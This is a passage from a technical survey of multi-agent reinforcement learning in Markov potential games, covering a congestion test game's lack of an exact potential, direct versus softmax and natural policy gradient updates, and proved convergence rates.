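| (B, B) to (A, B) | 1 | 1/(1 − γ) − (4 + γ(2 − c))/(1 − γ²) | 48.24 |
| (A, B) to (A, A) | 2 | (2 + γ(1 − c))/(1 − γ²) − 2/(1 − γ) | −298.49 |
| Total | | −2γ/(1 − γ²) | −99.50 |

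If the game had an exact potential, the total would be zero. Instead, it is 2γ/(1 − γ²) in size, about 99.5 at γ = 0.99, whatever the penalty. The penalty cancels because both agents incur it, and the values of the two separated outcomes also cancel. But agent 1 receives 1 more than agent 2 on every visit to the distancing state, so each of the two meeting outcomes is worth about 49.7 more to agent 1 at γ = 0.99. The total is the sum of these two gaps. At γ = 0, when future rewards don't count, the total is zero.

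The full game with eight agents fails in the same way. Suppose that in the safe state three agents always choose C, three always choose D, and the remaining two can choose either. If those two choose the same facility, it has five users and the game moves to the distancing state. There, all eight agents spread out evenly, with one of the two going to D and the other to A. With weights of 1 to 4, the same loop gives a total of 12γ/(1 − γ²), or about 597, and the total is nonzero for any weights that increase from A to D.

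The test game is therefore not a Markov potential game, so the convergence theorem that Leonardos and colleagues tested on it does not apply, and the learning rate specified in the theorem is not guaranteed to produce convergence here. The game lacked an exact potential even before they introduced unequal penalties. Later theorems for exact Markov potential games do not cover it either, so experiments on it provide evidence about how the algorithms behave outside the conditions of those theorems.

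The calculation also casts doubt on another condition proposed as sufficient for a potential. *Markov Population Potential Game* (Liu, Zhang and Yao, 2026), which credits the condition to Mguni and co-authors, says that for any fixed joint action, a change of state must change every agent's reward by the same amount. The test game satisfies this because distancing lowers each agent's reward by c, and each of its states has a potential. The game still has no exact potential in long-run values, so the condition, as the paper describes it, cannot be sufficient.

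### Weighted, ordinal and approximate potentials

A game without an exact potential can still have a weaker one. In a weighted Markov potential game, when agent i changes its policy, the change in Φ equals the change in that agent's value multiplied by a positive constant wᵢ, which can differ between agents. In an ordinal Markov potential game, Φ rises exactly when that agent's value rises. Leonardos and colleagues show that the potential of the single round is an ordinal potential for the Battle of the Sexes example.

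The two-agent test game has no weighted potential. With c = 5, the four changes in the table balance if agent 1's values are weighted about 1.34 times as heavily as agent 2's. But no weights work once the agents can randomise, because the share of time spent in each state then depends jointly on both agents' probabilities.

It does have an ordinal potential. Let p and q be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 choose B in the safe state, again with γ = 0.99 and c = 5. Agent 1 gains by raising p exactly when q is below about 0.858, and agent 2 gains by raising q exactly when p is below about 0.775. The function

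Φ(p, q) = −(p − 0.775)(q − 0.858)

increases in exactly the same cases. If both agents follow their own gradients in small steps, they end up at different facilities from almost every starting point, and neither can then gain by changing its choice in the safe state. So agents can reliably converge in a game to which the exact theorems don't apply. This calculation holds their distancing choices fixed, however, and does not establish that the eight-agent game has an ordinal potential.

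The convergence theorem of Leonardos and colleagues also holds for weighted potentials, with different constants. For ordinal potentials, they argue that policy gradient still reaches a Nash policy eventually, though they can't bound how long it takes. Their brief argument has a gap, because it treats the agents' gradient steps as gradient steps on the potential Φ. An ordinal potential matches only whether each agent's value rises or falls, so its gradient can differ from the agents' own gradients.

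Another approach is to allow a limited error. In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) look for the function whose changes most closely match the changes in an agent's value when that agent alone changes its policy. The largest remaining difference over all such policy changes is α. They prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such a function for some α, and that any joint policy that maximises it from every starting state is an α-Nash policy. Exact Markov potential games are the case α = 0.

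Every finite game is an α-potential game for some α, so the label is uninformative unless we know how large α is. Etesami (2026) points out in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* that when costs lie between 0 and 1, even a constant function achieves α = 1/(1 − γ). Only a value well below that is informative.

The loop test gives a lower bound on α. If Φ is off by at most α on each of four moves, the total around the loop is at most 4α. So α is at least 24.9 in the two-agent test game and at least 149 in the eight-agent one. In the two-agent game, an agent that stays at A while the other stays at B has a value of 100. Under an α-Nash policy, an agent could therefore still gain about a quarter of this value by changing its policy.

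Guo and colleagues also derive an upper bound for Markov congestion games, in which every state is a congestion game and the transitions depend on how many agents use each facility:

α ≤ 2ζγ |S| |E| Ψₘₐₓ / (N(1 − γ))

Here |S| is the number of states, |E| the number of facilities and N the number of agents. Ψₘₐₓ is the largest possible discounted sum of Rosenthal's potential. The constant ζ measures how sensitive the transition probabilities are to the share of agents at each facility. The bound is useful if these probabilities change gradually as the shares change.

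In the test game, one agent's move can change the probability of distancing from 0 to 1, which makes ζ equal to N/2, or 4. The bound is then 792 times Ψₘₐₓ, and a constant function does better for any moderate penalty.

Guo and colleagues note that the bound falls as N grows. But each agent's payoff in their model also has a factor of 1/N, because the agents divide a fixed total demand among themselves. Adding agents therefore does not tighten the bound relative to each agent's payoff.

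Their other main example is a team game in which each agent's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ. They prove that α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)², but a simpler argument gives a bound of 2κ/(1 − γ), which is 100 times smaller at γ = 0.99. If the potential is the long-run value of the common reward, the individual differences raise or lower an agent's value by at most κ/(1 − γ), and the tighter bound follows. This bound also fits their numerical estimates, in which α grows much more slowly with γ than their bound does. They obtained these estimates with a linear programme that has infinitely many constraints, one for each possible change of policy. In principle, the same method can bound α for any finite Markov game.

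A large α also weakens the theoretical guarantees for learning. In the bounds of Guo and colleagues on Nash regret, one term shrinks with more iterations, but another, which grows with N²α, does not. Etesami obtains a better result when the approximate potential is itself the discounted sum of some function of states and actions. In that case, α is added to the bound only once, without being multiplied by other factors.

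### Congestion games that keep an exact potential

A congestion game with changing states still has an exact potential function if congestion affects agents' rewards but not how they move between states. *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drivers crossing a road network. Each driver's state is her location, and at each step she takes an outgoing road or waits. She receives a fixed time penalty at each step until she arrives, and when she drives, she receives a further penalty equal to the number of drivers on her road. Other drivers can increase her penalty, but they don't affect which location she reaches.

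Zhou and colleagues prove that such a game is a Markov potential game if its rewards have a potential in the sense of the second definition and each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. An agent's remainder depends only on the other agents' states and actions, which the agent cannot influence, so its policy has no effect on its total remainder.

The single-step potential they print needs a correction. It contributes −N(N − 1)/2 for a road with N drivers. The resulting change in potential matches the change in a driver's reward when she switches roads, but is off by 1 when she switches between driving and waiting. Rosenthal's sum, which contributes −N(N + 1)/2 for each road, gives the right change in both cases if we also subtract the time cost of every driver who has not arrived. The game therefore does have a potential, as they conclude.

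The agents' policies must also be local, meaning each agent acts on its own state without seeing the others' states. Zhang and colleagues make this restriction explicit. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) states the same implication for policies that can depend on every agent's state, but that version is false. Suppose each of two agents sets its own next state to 0 or 1, and each agent's reward is the other's current state. No agent can change its own immediate reward, so a constant function is a potential for the rewards. Agent 1 gains by always choosing 1 instead of 0 if agent 2 copies agent 1's state, but not if agent 2 always chooses 0. Agent 2's value is the same whether it copies or not. If the agents switch between these policies one at a time until they return to where they started, the changes in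 the switching agent's value don't add up to zero. They would have to in a game with an exact potential, so this game doesn't have one.

Jordan and Kamgarpour's learning algorithm avoids this problem because it uses only local policies. They apply it to agents that receive noisy observations of their own states and choose actions based on their last few observations. To analyse these agents, they replace the original game with one whose states are these short histories, and they prove only that this new game has an approximate potential function.

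Assuming local transitions excludes much of what people usually mean by congestion. If a crowded road also slows drivers down, one driver's choice affects where the others are at the next step, and the theorem no longer applies. Liu and colleagues describe a somewhat weaker condition from Brock and co-authors, which lets agents share parts of the state. An agent's state and action still cannot affect how the other agents' states evolve.

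In independent-resource Markov congestion games, which Etesami credits to Cui and co-authors, each facility has its own state. Its next state depends on its current state and on how many agents use it, but not on what happens at other facilities. For example, a machine might slow down after heavy use, regardless of the load on nearby machines. The 16-state version of the test game, in which each facility is either normal or congested, has this structure.

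Even with independent facilities, a game may lack an exact potential, because an agent can still change the future state of the facility it uses. Etesami proves that these games have an approximate potential whose error depends on how strongly the agents' choices affect the facilities' states. As that influence goes to zero, the part of the learning error that more training cannot remove also goes to zero. For general Markov games, Etesami measures such influence on a scale from 0 to 1, as the largest change one agent's action can make to the probabilities of the next state. The two-state test game scores 1, because a single agent's move can decide whether the game enters the distancing state.

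Liu and colleagues consider a population so large that no single traveller affects the state. They prove that an exact potential exists under two conditions. First, adding travellers to one option must change the reward of a second option by as much as adding travellers to the second changes the reward of the first. Second, if transitions depend on the traffic, the effects of a small increase in traffic must cancel out across the population.

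They acknowledge that transport systems often meet the first condition but generally not the second. When only the first holds, maximising the same function still leads to an approximate equilibrium, in which the long-run values of any two actions in use differ by at most ε. This equilibrium is weaker than an ε-Nash policy because it doesn't limit how much a traveller could gain by switching to an action that nobody uses.

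## How do direct and softmax policies turn the same gradient into different steps?

An agent that learns by policy gradient can turn its gradient into new action probabilities in more than one way. With direct parameterisation, the agent stores the probabilities and changes them. With softmax parameterisation, it stores a score for each action and computes the probabilities from the scores. Each parameterisation has two common update rules. All four rules use the same long-run value Qᵢ(s, a) of each action, averaged over the other agents' choices. Yet from the same policy and with the same step size, one rule can move a probability more than 2,000 times as far as another.

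### Changing the probabilities

An agent's policy in one state is a list of probabilities, one for each action, that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is the simplex. It is a line segment with two actions and a triangle with three. Each corner puts all the probability on one action.

Leonardos and colleagues use projected policy gradient, which adds a multiple of the gradient to the probabilities:

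πᵢ(· | s) ← Proj[ πᵢ(· | s) + η · d(s) · Qᵢ(s, ·) / (1 − γ) ]

The dot stands for all of agent i's actions at once, and η is the step size. As before, d(s) is the state's share of play and γ is the discount factor. After the addition, the numbers usually no longer sum to 1. Proj replaces them with the nearest point of the simplex in Euclidean distance. To find this point, the agent subtracts the same amount from every number and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the total is 1.

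Projected Q-ascent, which Ding and colleagues brought to Markov potential games, leaves out the factor in front of the values:

πᵢ(· | s) ← Proj[ πᵢ(· | s) + η · Qᵢ(s, ·) ]

Rarely visited states then no longer get smaller updates than the others. With γ = 0.99, the missing factor d(s)/(1 − γ) is 50 for a state visited half the time and 1 for a state visited a hundredth of the time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Projected Policy Gradient for Any Constant Step Sizes*, describe Q-ascent as a preconditioned version of projected policy gradient, meaning that it rescales the gradient before using it. They also point out that for a single agent, an infinitely large step turns projected policy gradient into policy iteration, a classic method that switches directly to the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

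The projection can set an action's probability to zero. Suppose all eight agents in the two-state test game choose uniformly at random in the safe state, where the four facilities have weights of 1 to 4. Whichever facility an agent picks, the expected number of users there is 2.75, including itself, so the facilities give average rewards of 2.75, 5.5, 8.25 and 11. If the agent considers only immediate rewards and takes one projected Q-ascent step of size 0.1, its probabilities change from 0.25 each to 0 for facility A and 0.06, 0.33 and 0.61 for the others.

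### Changing the scores

A softmax policy has a score θᵢ(s, a) for every state and action, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores:

πᵢ(a | s) = exp(θᵢ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(θᵢ(s, b))

Any scores give valid probabilities, so the agent needs no projection. But no finite scores give a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

To use the gradient, the agent must work out how its value changes with the scores. A small increase in the score of action a raises the probability of a at the rate πᵢ(a | s)(1 − πᵢ(a | s)) and lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate πᵢ(a | s)πᵢ(b | s). Multiplying these rates by the direct gradient and adding them up gives softmax policy gradient:

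θᵢ(s, a) ← θᵢ(s, a) + η · d(s) · πᵢ(a | s) · Aᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here Aᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s) is the advantage of action a, or how much more return the agent expects from taking a in state s than from following its current policy there. The softmax gradient includes a factor of πᵢ(a | s) that the direct gradient lacks, so the softmax update makes only a small change to the score of an action the agent rarely takes, however valuable that action is.

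The natural policy gradient corrects for this. It multiplies the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the scores affect the distribution of actions. With a separate score for each state and action, the calculation simplifies. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* shows that it amounts to dividing each component by d(s) · πᵢ(a | s), which leaves

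θᵢ(s, a) ← θᵢ(s, a) + η · Aᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Adding to a score multiplies the corresponding probability, so the same update is

πᵢ(a | s) ← πᵢ(a | s) · exp( η · Aᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ) ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Game theorists know this rule as multiplicative weights.

Papers differ on whether to include the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the exponent. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) includes it, while *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) leaves it out. With γ = 0.99, the same η therefore changes the scores 100 times as much in the first paper as in the second.

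### One step from the same policy

The simplest case has one agent, one state and no future rewards, so d(s) = 1, γ = 0, and the two direct updates are the same. Suppose the agent has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, takes the better one with probability 0.01, and uses a step size of 0.1.

Projected Q-ascent adds 0.1 to the better action's probability, which makes the two probabilities 0.11 and 0.99. They sum to 1.10, so the projection subtracts 0.05 from each, and the better action's probability ends at 0.06.

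Natural policy gradient multiplies the odds of the better action by exp(0.1), or about 1.105. This raises its probability to about 0.011.

Under softmax policy gradient, the better action has an advantage of 0.99, but the update multiplies this by the action's probability of 0.01 and by the step size. The better action's score rises by 0.00099 and the other action's score falls by the same amount, so the better action's probability rises by only about 0.00002.

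| Update | Starting from 0.01 | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Q-ascent | 0.06 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Natural policy gradient | 0.01104 | 0.525 | 0.99094 |
| Softmax policy gradient | 0.01002 | 0.5125 | 0.99002 |

From a probability of 0.99, the direct update would overshoot to 1.04 and −0.04, which the projection turns into exactly 1 and 0. Both softmax methods get closer to 1 but can never reach it, so they can only approach the test game's deterministic Nash policies, which a direct policy can reach.

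The two softmax methods also spread probability more evenly across the facilities in the random starting position from the test game. Projected Q-ascent gives the four facilities probabilities of 0, 0.06, 0.33 and 0.61, while natural policy gradient gives them 0.16, 0.21, 0.27 and 0.36, and softmax policy gradient gives them 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28.

No constant step size makes the methods equivalent. To match the direct step from 0.5 to 0.55, natural policy gradient needs a step size of 0.2 and softmax policy gradient needs 0.4. To match the direct step from 0.01 to 0.06, they need about 1.8 and 93. An experiment that gives all the methods the same η therefore does not compare them fairly.

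Theorists also prescribe different step sizes for the two methods. Alatur and colleagues' theorems use (1 − γ)/(4φ Σᵢ Kᵢ) for projected Q-ascent and (1 − γ)/(2φ√N) for natural policy gradient, where N is the number of agents, Kᵢ is the number of actions of agent i and φ is the largest size of the single-step potential. For eight agents with four actions each, the step size for natural policy gradient is about 23 times that for projected Q-ascent. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (Cen, Chen and Chi, 2022) tests both kinds of method on a one-shot game with four agents and 20 actions each. It uses a step size of about 0.25 for natural policy gradient. For the direct method it uses 0.00625, the largest value that earlier theory allowed.

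### Mirror descent separates geometry from parameterisation

Projected Q-ascent and natural policy gradient look unrelated, but Alatur and colleagues obtain both from one rule, policy mirror descent. In each state, the agent picks the new policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) · Qᵢ(s, a) − D(π, πᵢ(· | s)) / η

The first term rewards valuable actions, and the second penalizes moving away from the current policy. D measures how far apart two policies are, and a larger η weakens the penalty. Without the penalty, the agent would switch to the action with the highest value.

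If D is half the squared Euclidean distance, completing the square shows that the policy π that maximises the expression is the point of the simplex nearest to πᵢ(· | s) + η · Qᵢ(s, ·). This update is called projected Q-ascent.

Now suppose D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/πᵢ(a | s)). At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so Qᵢ(s, a) − log(π(a)/πᵢ(a | s))/η must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives πᵢ(a | s) · exp(η · Qᵢ(s, a)), up to normalisation, which is the natural policy gradient update. Advantages give the same update as values, because they differ from values by the same number for every action, and that number cancels in the normalisation.

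The two distances differ most near the edge of the simplex. In Euclidean distance, moving from 0.01 to 0.06 is as far as moving from 0.5 to 0.55. The KL divergence is about 0.059 for the first move and 0.005 for the second, because the first multiplies a probability by six and the second by 1.1. This is why natural policy gradient moves so little from 0.01. It also never reduces an action's probability to zero, because the marginal penalty for reducing a probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

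Parameterisation and geometry are therefore separate choices. An agent can run natural policy gradient without any scores by storing its probabilities and updating them multiplicatively. Softmax policy gradient uses Euclidean geometry, but measures distance between scores instead of probabilities. When a paper compares "direct" with "softmax" and the softmax method is natural policy gradient, much of the measured difference comes from the KL geometry.

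Projection can also be used with KL geometry, as Etesami does for Markov congestion games. The projection is presumably meant to keep every action's probability above a small minimum, since the accompanying exploration assumption covers only policies that meet this condition.

Projected policy gradient can also be described as mirror descent, with one adjustment. Ordinary mirror descent would use the full gradient, including the factor d(s)/(1 − γ), and penalise movement equally in all states. Alatur and colleagues explain that their rule is equivalent to weighting the penalty in each state by d(s). Movement in a rarely visited state is then penalised only lightly, which offsets the weak gradient there.

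### Why softmax gradients fade in the corners

In the two-action example, let p be the probability of the better action. Until p reaches the boundary, a direct step adds η/2 to it, whatever its value. A small softmax gradient step adds about 2ηp²(1 − p)², because the factor p(1 − p) enters twice, once in the gradient and again when the agent turns the new scores into probabilities. A small natural policy gradient step adds about ηp(1 − p), because it removes the factor from the gradient but not from the conversion to probabilities.

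Softmax policy gradient is very slow when the better action has a small probability, because its steps scale with the square of that probability. If the better action starts at one in a million and the step size is 0.1, reaching a probability of one half takes 10 steps with direct policy gradient, about 140 with natural policy gradient, and about 5 million with softmax policy gradient.

The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so the gradient shrinks equally near the right corner and the wrong one. The gradient with respect to the scores has length 0.014 at both p = 0.99 and p = 0.01, but the agent could gain only 0.01 by switching to the best policy at p = 0.99, compared with 0.99 at p = 0.01. A small softmax gradient is therefore not evidence that an agent is near its best response.

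Zhang and colleagues prove that in the many-agent setting every deterministic policy has a zero softmax gradient, whether or not it is a Nash policy. They also bound what agent i could gain by changing its policy:

gain ≤ √Kᵢ · (M / c) · (length of agent i's gradient)

M is large if play rarely visits some state. c is the smallest probability, over all states, that the agent gives to its currently best actions. When c is close to zero, the gradient can be almost zero even when the possible gain is large. Direct policies don't have this problem. Leonardos and colleagues show that in a Markov potential game, any point where the projected gradient of the potential is close to zero is close to a Nash policy.

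With three or more actions, a bad action can push a softmax policy further toward a suboptimal one. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies one agent with actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose nearly all its probability is on the second action. The third action pulls the agent's average reward below 0.9, which gives the second action a positive advantage. The softmax gradient multiplies each action's advantage by its probability, so the second action's score rises by nearly its full advantage, while the best action's score barely moves. Near this corner, the best action's score gains on the second's only if the best action is at least four times as likely as the worst.

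In their illustration, the agent starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The second action's score initially rises over four times as fast as the best action's because the agent takes it more often. Softmax policy gradient moves toward the wrong corner and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape. More actions can also prolong the delay. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs a problem in which softmax gradient ascent, with step sizes of at most 1, stays in a poor region for a number of iterations proportional to the number of actions.

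Mei and Osband reweight each action's contribution to the update. Rare actions that beat the average keep nearly their full weight, while those below it get almost none. This stops the bad actions from reinforcing the wrong one, but it doesn't remove the other cause of slow learning, the small probability of the best action. In the two-action example at p = 0.01, there is no third action to suppress, so the remedy leaves the step almost unchanged. Their theorems also concern a single agent with a separate score for every state and action. In a counterexample where two states share a score, ordinary policy gradient finds the best available policy and the new method doesn't.

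Natural policy gradient largely avoids the trap for a single agent, but Sun and colleagues point out that it can still stall with several. Each agent's correction cancels the effect of its own action probabilities, but not the effect of the other agents' probabilities. If an action earns a high reward only when another agent takes an action it rarely chooses, the first action's average advantage is small, and so is the natural gradient step. An agent may also have reduced an action's probability to nearly zero by the time the others' behaviour makes it the best response.

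Zhang and colleagues observed such a stall in a game with one state and two agents who shared the same reward. One agent had three actions and the other had two, and both started with equal probabilities. Between about iterations 100 and 400, natural policy gradient stayed in a region where the gradient and c were both close to zero but the Nash gap was not. It eventually left. Convergence theorems for softmax policies rely on the algorithm leaving such regions, and their bounds on convergence time include the constant c.

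### Keeping policies away from the corners

Regularisation adds a term to each agent's objective that favours less extreme policies. Zhang and colleagues use a log-barrier, λ Σₛ Σₐ log πᵢ(a | s), where λ sets its strength. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as any probability approaches zero, so no agent can afford to abandon an action. The gradient for the score of action a becomes

d(s) · πᵢ(a | s) · Aᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ) + λ(1 − Kᵢ · πᵢ(a | s))

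As the action's probability approaches zero, the first part still shrinks toward zero, but the second approaches λ. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 0.003 in their experiment. With that value and p at one in a million, the barrier makes the gradient in the two-action example about 3,000 times as large.

The log-barrier also slightly changes the agent's target. In the same example, the agent settles at a probability of about 0.997 instead of 1 and loses about 0.003 in value. The log-barrier adds at most λ · K · M to the guaranteed Nash gap, where K is the largest number of actions any agent has. If some policy visits a state only 1% of the time, M is at least 100. With four actions, this bound is then at least 400λ, so λ must be very small to guarantee a small Nash gap.

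Zhang and colleagues weight the barrier equally in all states. If they weighted it by how often play visits each state, its gradient would depend on the other agents' policies, and the agents could no longer compute it separately. Natural policy gradient divides the barrier's gradient by the action's probability, which produces a term proportional to λ/πᵢ(a | s). This term can become very large when the probability is small, so in their experiment they capped each change in a score at 1 to keep the method stable.

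Entropy regularisation is the more common choice in practice. It adds τ times the entropy of the agent's policy, −Σₐ πᵢ(a) log πᵢ(a), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. For a one-shot game, Cen and colleagues write the natural policy gradient update as

πᵢ(a) ← πᵢ(a)^(1 − ητ) · exp(η · rᵢ(a)) / Z

where rᵢ(a) is the expected payoff of action a given the others' policies. The exponent 1 − ητ is slightly below 1, so each update shrinks the existing differences between the log-probabilities before adding the new payoffs. The agents stop changing when each plays action a with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ(a)/τ). Economists call this outcome a quantal response equilibrium. Agents choose better actions more often, but still make mistakes.

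Agents choose the worse action more often when the actions are closer in value. With τ = 0.1, an agent picks the better of two actions 99.995% of the time if their values differ by 1, but only 73% of the time if they differ by 0.1. The bias in the Nash gap is at most τ log K, so a small enough τ still yields an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Entropy pushes less strongly than the log-barrier near the corners. Under plain softmax policy gradient, it contributes roughly τπ log(1/π) to an action's score when the action's probability π is small, and this also fades to zero as π does. Zhang and colleagues chose the log-barrier partly for this reason. They stress that they chose it because they could prove more about it, and that their results don't show that it works better in practice.

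In Cen and colleagues' experiment, natural policy gradient approached its quantal response equilibrium faster with τ = 0.01 than with τ = 0.001, but its Nash gap stopped shrinking early at τ = 0.01 and became much smaller at τ = 0.001. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with enough entropy, the agents approach a quantal response equilibrium at a fast, geometric rate, even in many games without a potential. But the proof requires so much entropy that this equilibrium can't approximate a Nash equilibrium.

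## How fast is each parameterisation proved to reach a Nash policy?

With direct policies, independent learners in a Markov potential game provably find an ε-Nash policy within on the order of 1/ε² iterations, so halving the permitted Nash gap quadruples the bound. For softmax policies, Sun and colleagues prove a faster rate, of order 1/ε, but their theorem requires stronger assumptions and its bound contains constants that depend on the learning run.

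The theorems in this section assume that the game has an exact potential, that every agent knows its exact gradient or action values at each iteration, and that play visits every state with positive probability, whatever the policies. They do not cover the two-state test game, which has no exact potential. To show how large the bounds are, the examples below use a version of that game in which all agents receive the same reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The shared reward guarantees an exact potential. This version keeps the eight agents, four facilities and transition rule, with γ = 0.99, equally likely starting states and ε = 0.1. No agent's value can exceed 100, so ε is a thousandth of the largest possible value.

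### The proof for direct policies

The agents' separate projected steps amount to one projected step on the potential Φ. Leonardos and colleagues therefore need to show only that gradient ascent on Φ soon reaches a point where the slope is small, and that such a point is close to a Nash policy.

Each agent computes its gradient at the current joint policy, but the gradient changes as the agents move. Leonardos and colleagues show that it changes by at most β times the distance moved, where β = 2NγK/(1 − γ)³ for N agents with at most K actions each. With a step size of 1/β, this change is too small to cancel the gain in the potential Φ. Let g be the distance the joint policy moves in one iteration, divided by the step size. This quantity measures the slope of Φ in the directions open to the agents. Each iteration raises Φ by at least g²/(2β). Since Φ cannot rise by more than its range, Φₘₐₓ,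 at least one of any T iterations has g² ≤ 2βΦₘₐₓ/T.

Gradient ascent can stop at a point where the slope is zero but much better points exist. That is acceptable here, because a Nash policy requires only that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. For a direct policy, a small slope implies that the agent can gain little while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Even a saddle point of Φ, such as the mixed equilibrium of the three-driver road game, is a Nash policy.

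An agent's total gain from switching to its best response is the sum of its gains in each state, weighted by how often play visits that state after the switch. The gradient weights the same gains by how often play visits each state before the switch. The gradient can therefore be small even when the possible gain is large, if play rarely visits a state now but would visit it often after the switch. The distribution mismatch coefficient D limits this effect. It is the largest ratio, over all joint policies and states, of a state's discounted share of play to the probability that play starts there.

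In the shared-reward game, agents who return to the safe state at once and stay there spend 99.5% of discounted time in it. Half of all runs start in the safe state, so the ratio of time spent there to the probability of starting there is 0.995/0.5 = 1.99. No policy gives a larger ratio for either state, so D is 1.99. If only 1% of runs started in the distancing state, D would be about 99.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that if the slope is at most g in every direction open to the agents, the Nash gap is at most √S · D · g/(1 − γ), where S is the number of states. The slope after a step is at most twice the g of that step. Combining these facts gives the number of iterations in their theorem:

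T = 16 N γ K S D² Φₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

(Their printed proof uses the distance moved where it needs that distance divided by the step size. With this correction, the constants come out as stated.)

For eight agents, four actions, two states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10¹⁵ × D²Φₘₐₓ iterations. In the shared-reward game, D² is about 4 and Φₘₐₓ is at most 100, which gives 4 × 10¹⁷ iterations. At a million iterations per second, that would take nearly 13,000 years. By comparison, the 2024 experiment that tested the Frank-Wolfe method on the original game ran for 150 iterations.

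Most of the number comes from the discount factor, because the five powers of 1/(1 − γ) contribute 10¹⁰. Three of them come from β, and two come from the conversion of slope into Nash gap, which the proof then squares. Relaxing the target to ε = 10, a tenth of the largest possible value, lowers the bound only to 4 × 10¹³. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, with the gradient changing as fast as possible and the hidden gains as large as D allows.

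The theorem also guarantees only that at least one of the joint policies produced during training is an ε-Nash policy. It doesn't identify which one, and independent agents can't easily find out, because the Nash gap depends on every agent's best response to all the others.

The argument extends beyond ordinary rewards. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, study agents whose utility can be any suitable concave function of how often they visit each state and take each action. For example, an agent might want to match an expert's behaviour, or a team might want to spread evenly over an area. Barakat and colleagues prove that a small slope still implies a small possible gain for each agent. When these utilities have a potential, projected policy gradient again needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations.

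### Projected Q-ascent and the number of states

Ding and colleagues prove that projected Q-ascent also needs order 1/ε² iterations, with a bound that does not explicitly contain the number of states. They bound the Nash regret, or average gap, which is stronger than bounding the gap at the best iterate. It is also easier to use, because if the average gap is ε and the agents stop at a shared random iteration, the gap there is below 10ε with probability at least 90%.

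Ding and colleagues' bound can use a smaller mismatch coefficient than D. D compares a state's share of play with the distribution of starting states, while their minimax coefficient, κ̃, compares it with the fixed distribution that makes the largest ratio as small as possible. κ̃ therefore never exceeds D or the number of states. In the shared-reward game, κ̃ is about 2 for either starting distribution above, even though D rises to 99 when few runs start in the distancing state.

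Alatur and colleagues later tightened the analysis of the same algorithm. Their theorem guarantees an average gap of at most ε after

T = 288 φ² κ̃ Σᵢ Kᵢ / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

iterations, where φ is the largest size of the single-step potential. For the shared-reward game this is about 2 × 10¹⁴, or some 2,000 times less than the bound for projected policy gradient. By their account, the bound of Ding and colleagues grows with the fourth power of κ̃. The improvement requires a narrower class of games, in which the long-run potential is a discounted sum of some function of states and actions. Ding and colleagues allow any long-run potential.

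### Why softmax bounds contain the constant c

In the two-action example from the previous section, if the actions' values differ by δ and the agent takes the better one with probability p, its Nash gap is δ(1 − p). To show what changes with softmax policies, the table gives how much one small step of size η raises the agent's value, first exactly and then in terms of the gap.

| Update | Increase in value | Compared with the gap |
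|---|---|---|
| Projected Q-ascent | ηδ²/2 | at least (η/2) · gap² |
| Natural policy gradient | ηδ²p(1 − p) | at least ηp · gap² |
| Softmax policy gradient | 2ηδ²p²(1 − p)² | exactly 2ηp² · gap² |

Every row gives a bound of order 1/ε² on the number of iterations. The value can't rise by more than its range, so the sum of the squared gaps over the run is bounded. The average squared gap therefore shrinks like 1/T, and the average gap like 1/√T. In the softmax rows, a small p weakens the guarantee, and more so for the plain gradient, where p enters the bound twice.

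The theorems for many agents follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues' bounds on the number of iterations contain 1/c for natural policy gradient and 1/c² for softmax policy gradient. As before, c is the smallest probability given to the currently best actions, now taken over all agents and the whole run. The bounds for direct policies contain no such constant, because a projected step can raise an action's probability from zero as easily as from one half.

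For a single agent, the analogous constant concerns an optimal action that never changes. With several agents, the best action depends on what the others are doing, so c can fall sharply mid-run. The driver in the earlier example learns to take road B because her rivals always take A. If her probability of choosing B reaches 0.999 before they start choosing by coin toss, her best action becomes A, and the probability on her best action falls from 0.999 to 0.001.

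Zhang and colleagues also prove that wherever the softmax gradient is zero, this probability is 1 if the joint policy is a Nash policy and 0 if it isn't. A small c is therefore a sign that the run has passed near a point where the gradient is zero but the policy isn't Nash. Nobody can work out c from the rules of the game before the run.

Softmax policy gradient can itself be slow, so the slow rates are not just a weakness of the proofs. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) cites a result by Li and co-authors that the method can take exponential time even with a single agent. A Markov decision process is a Markov potential game with one agent, so the result applies to Markov potential games too.

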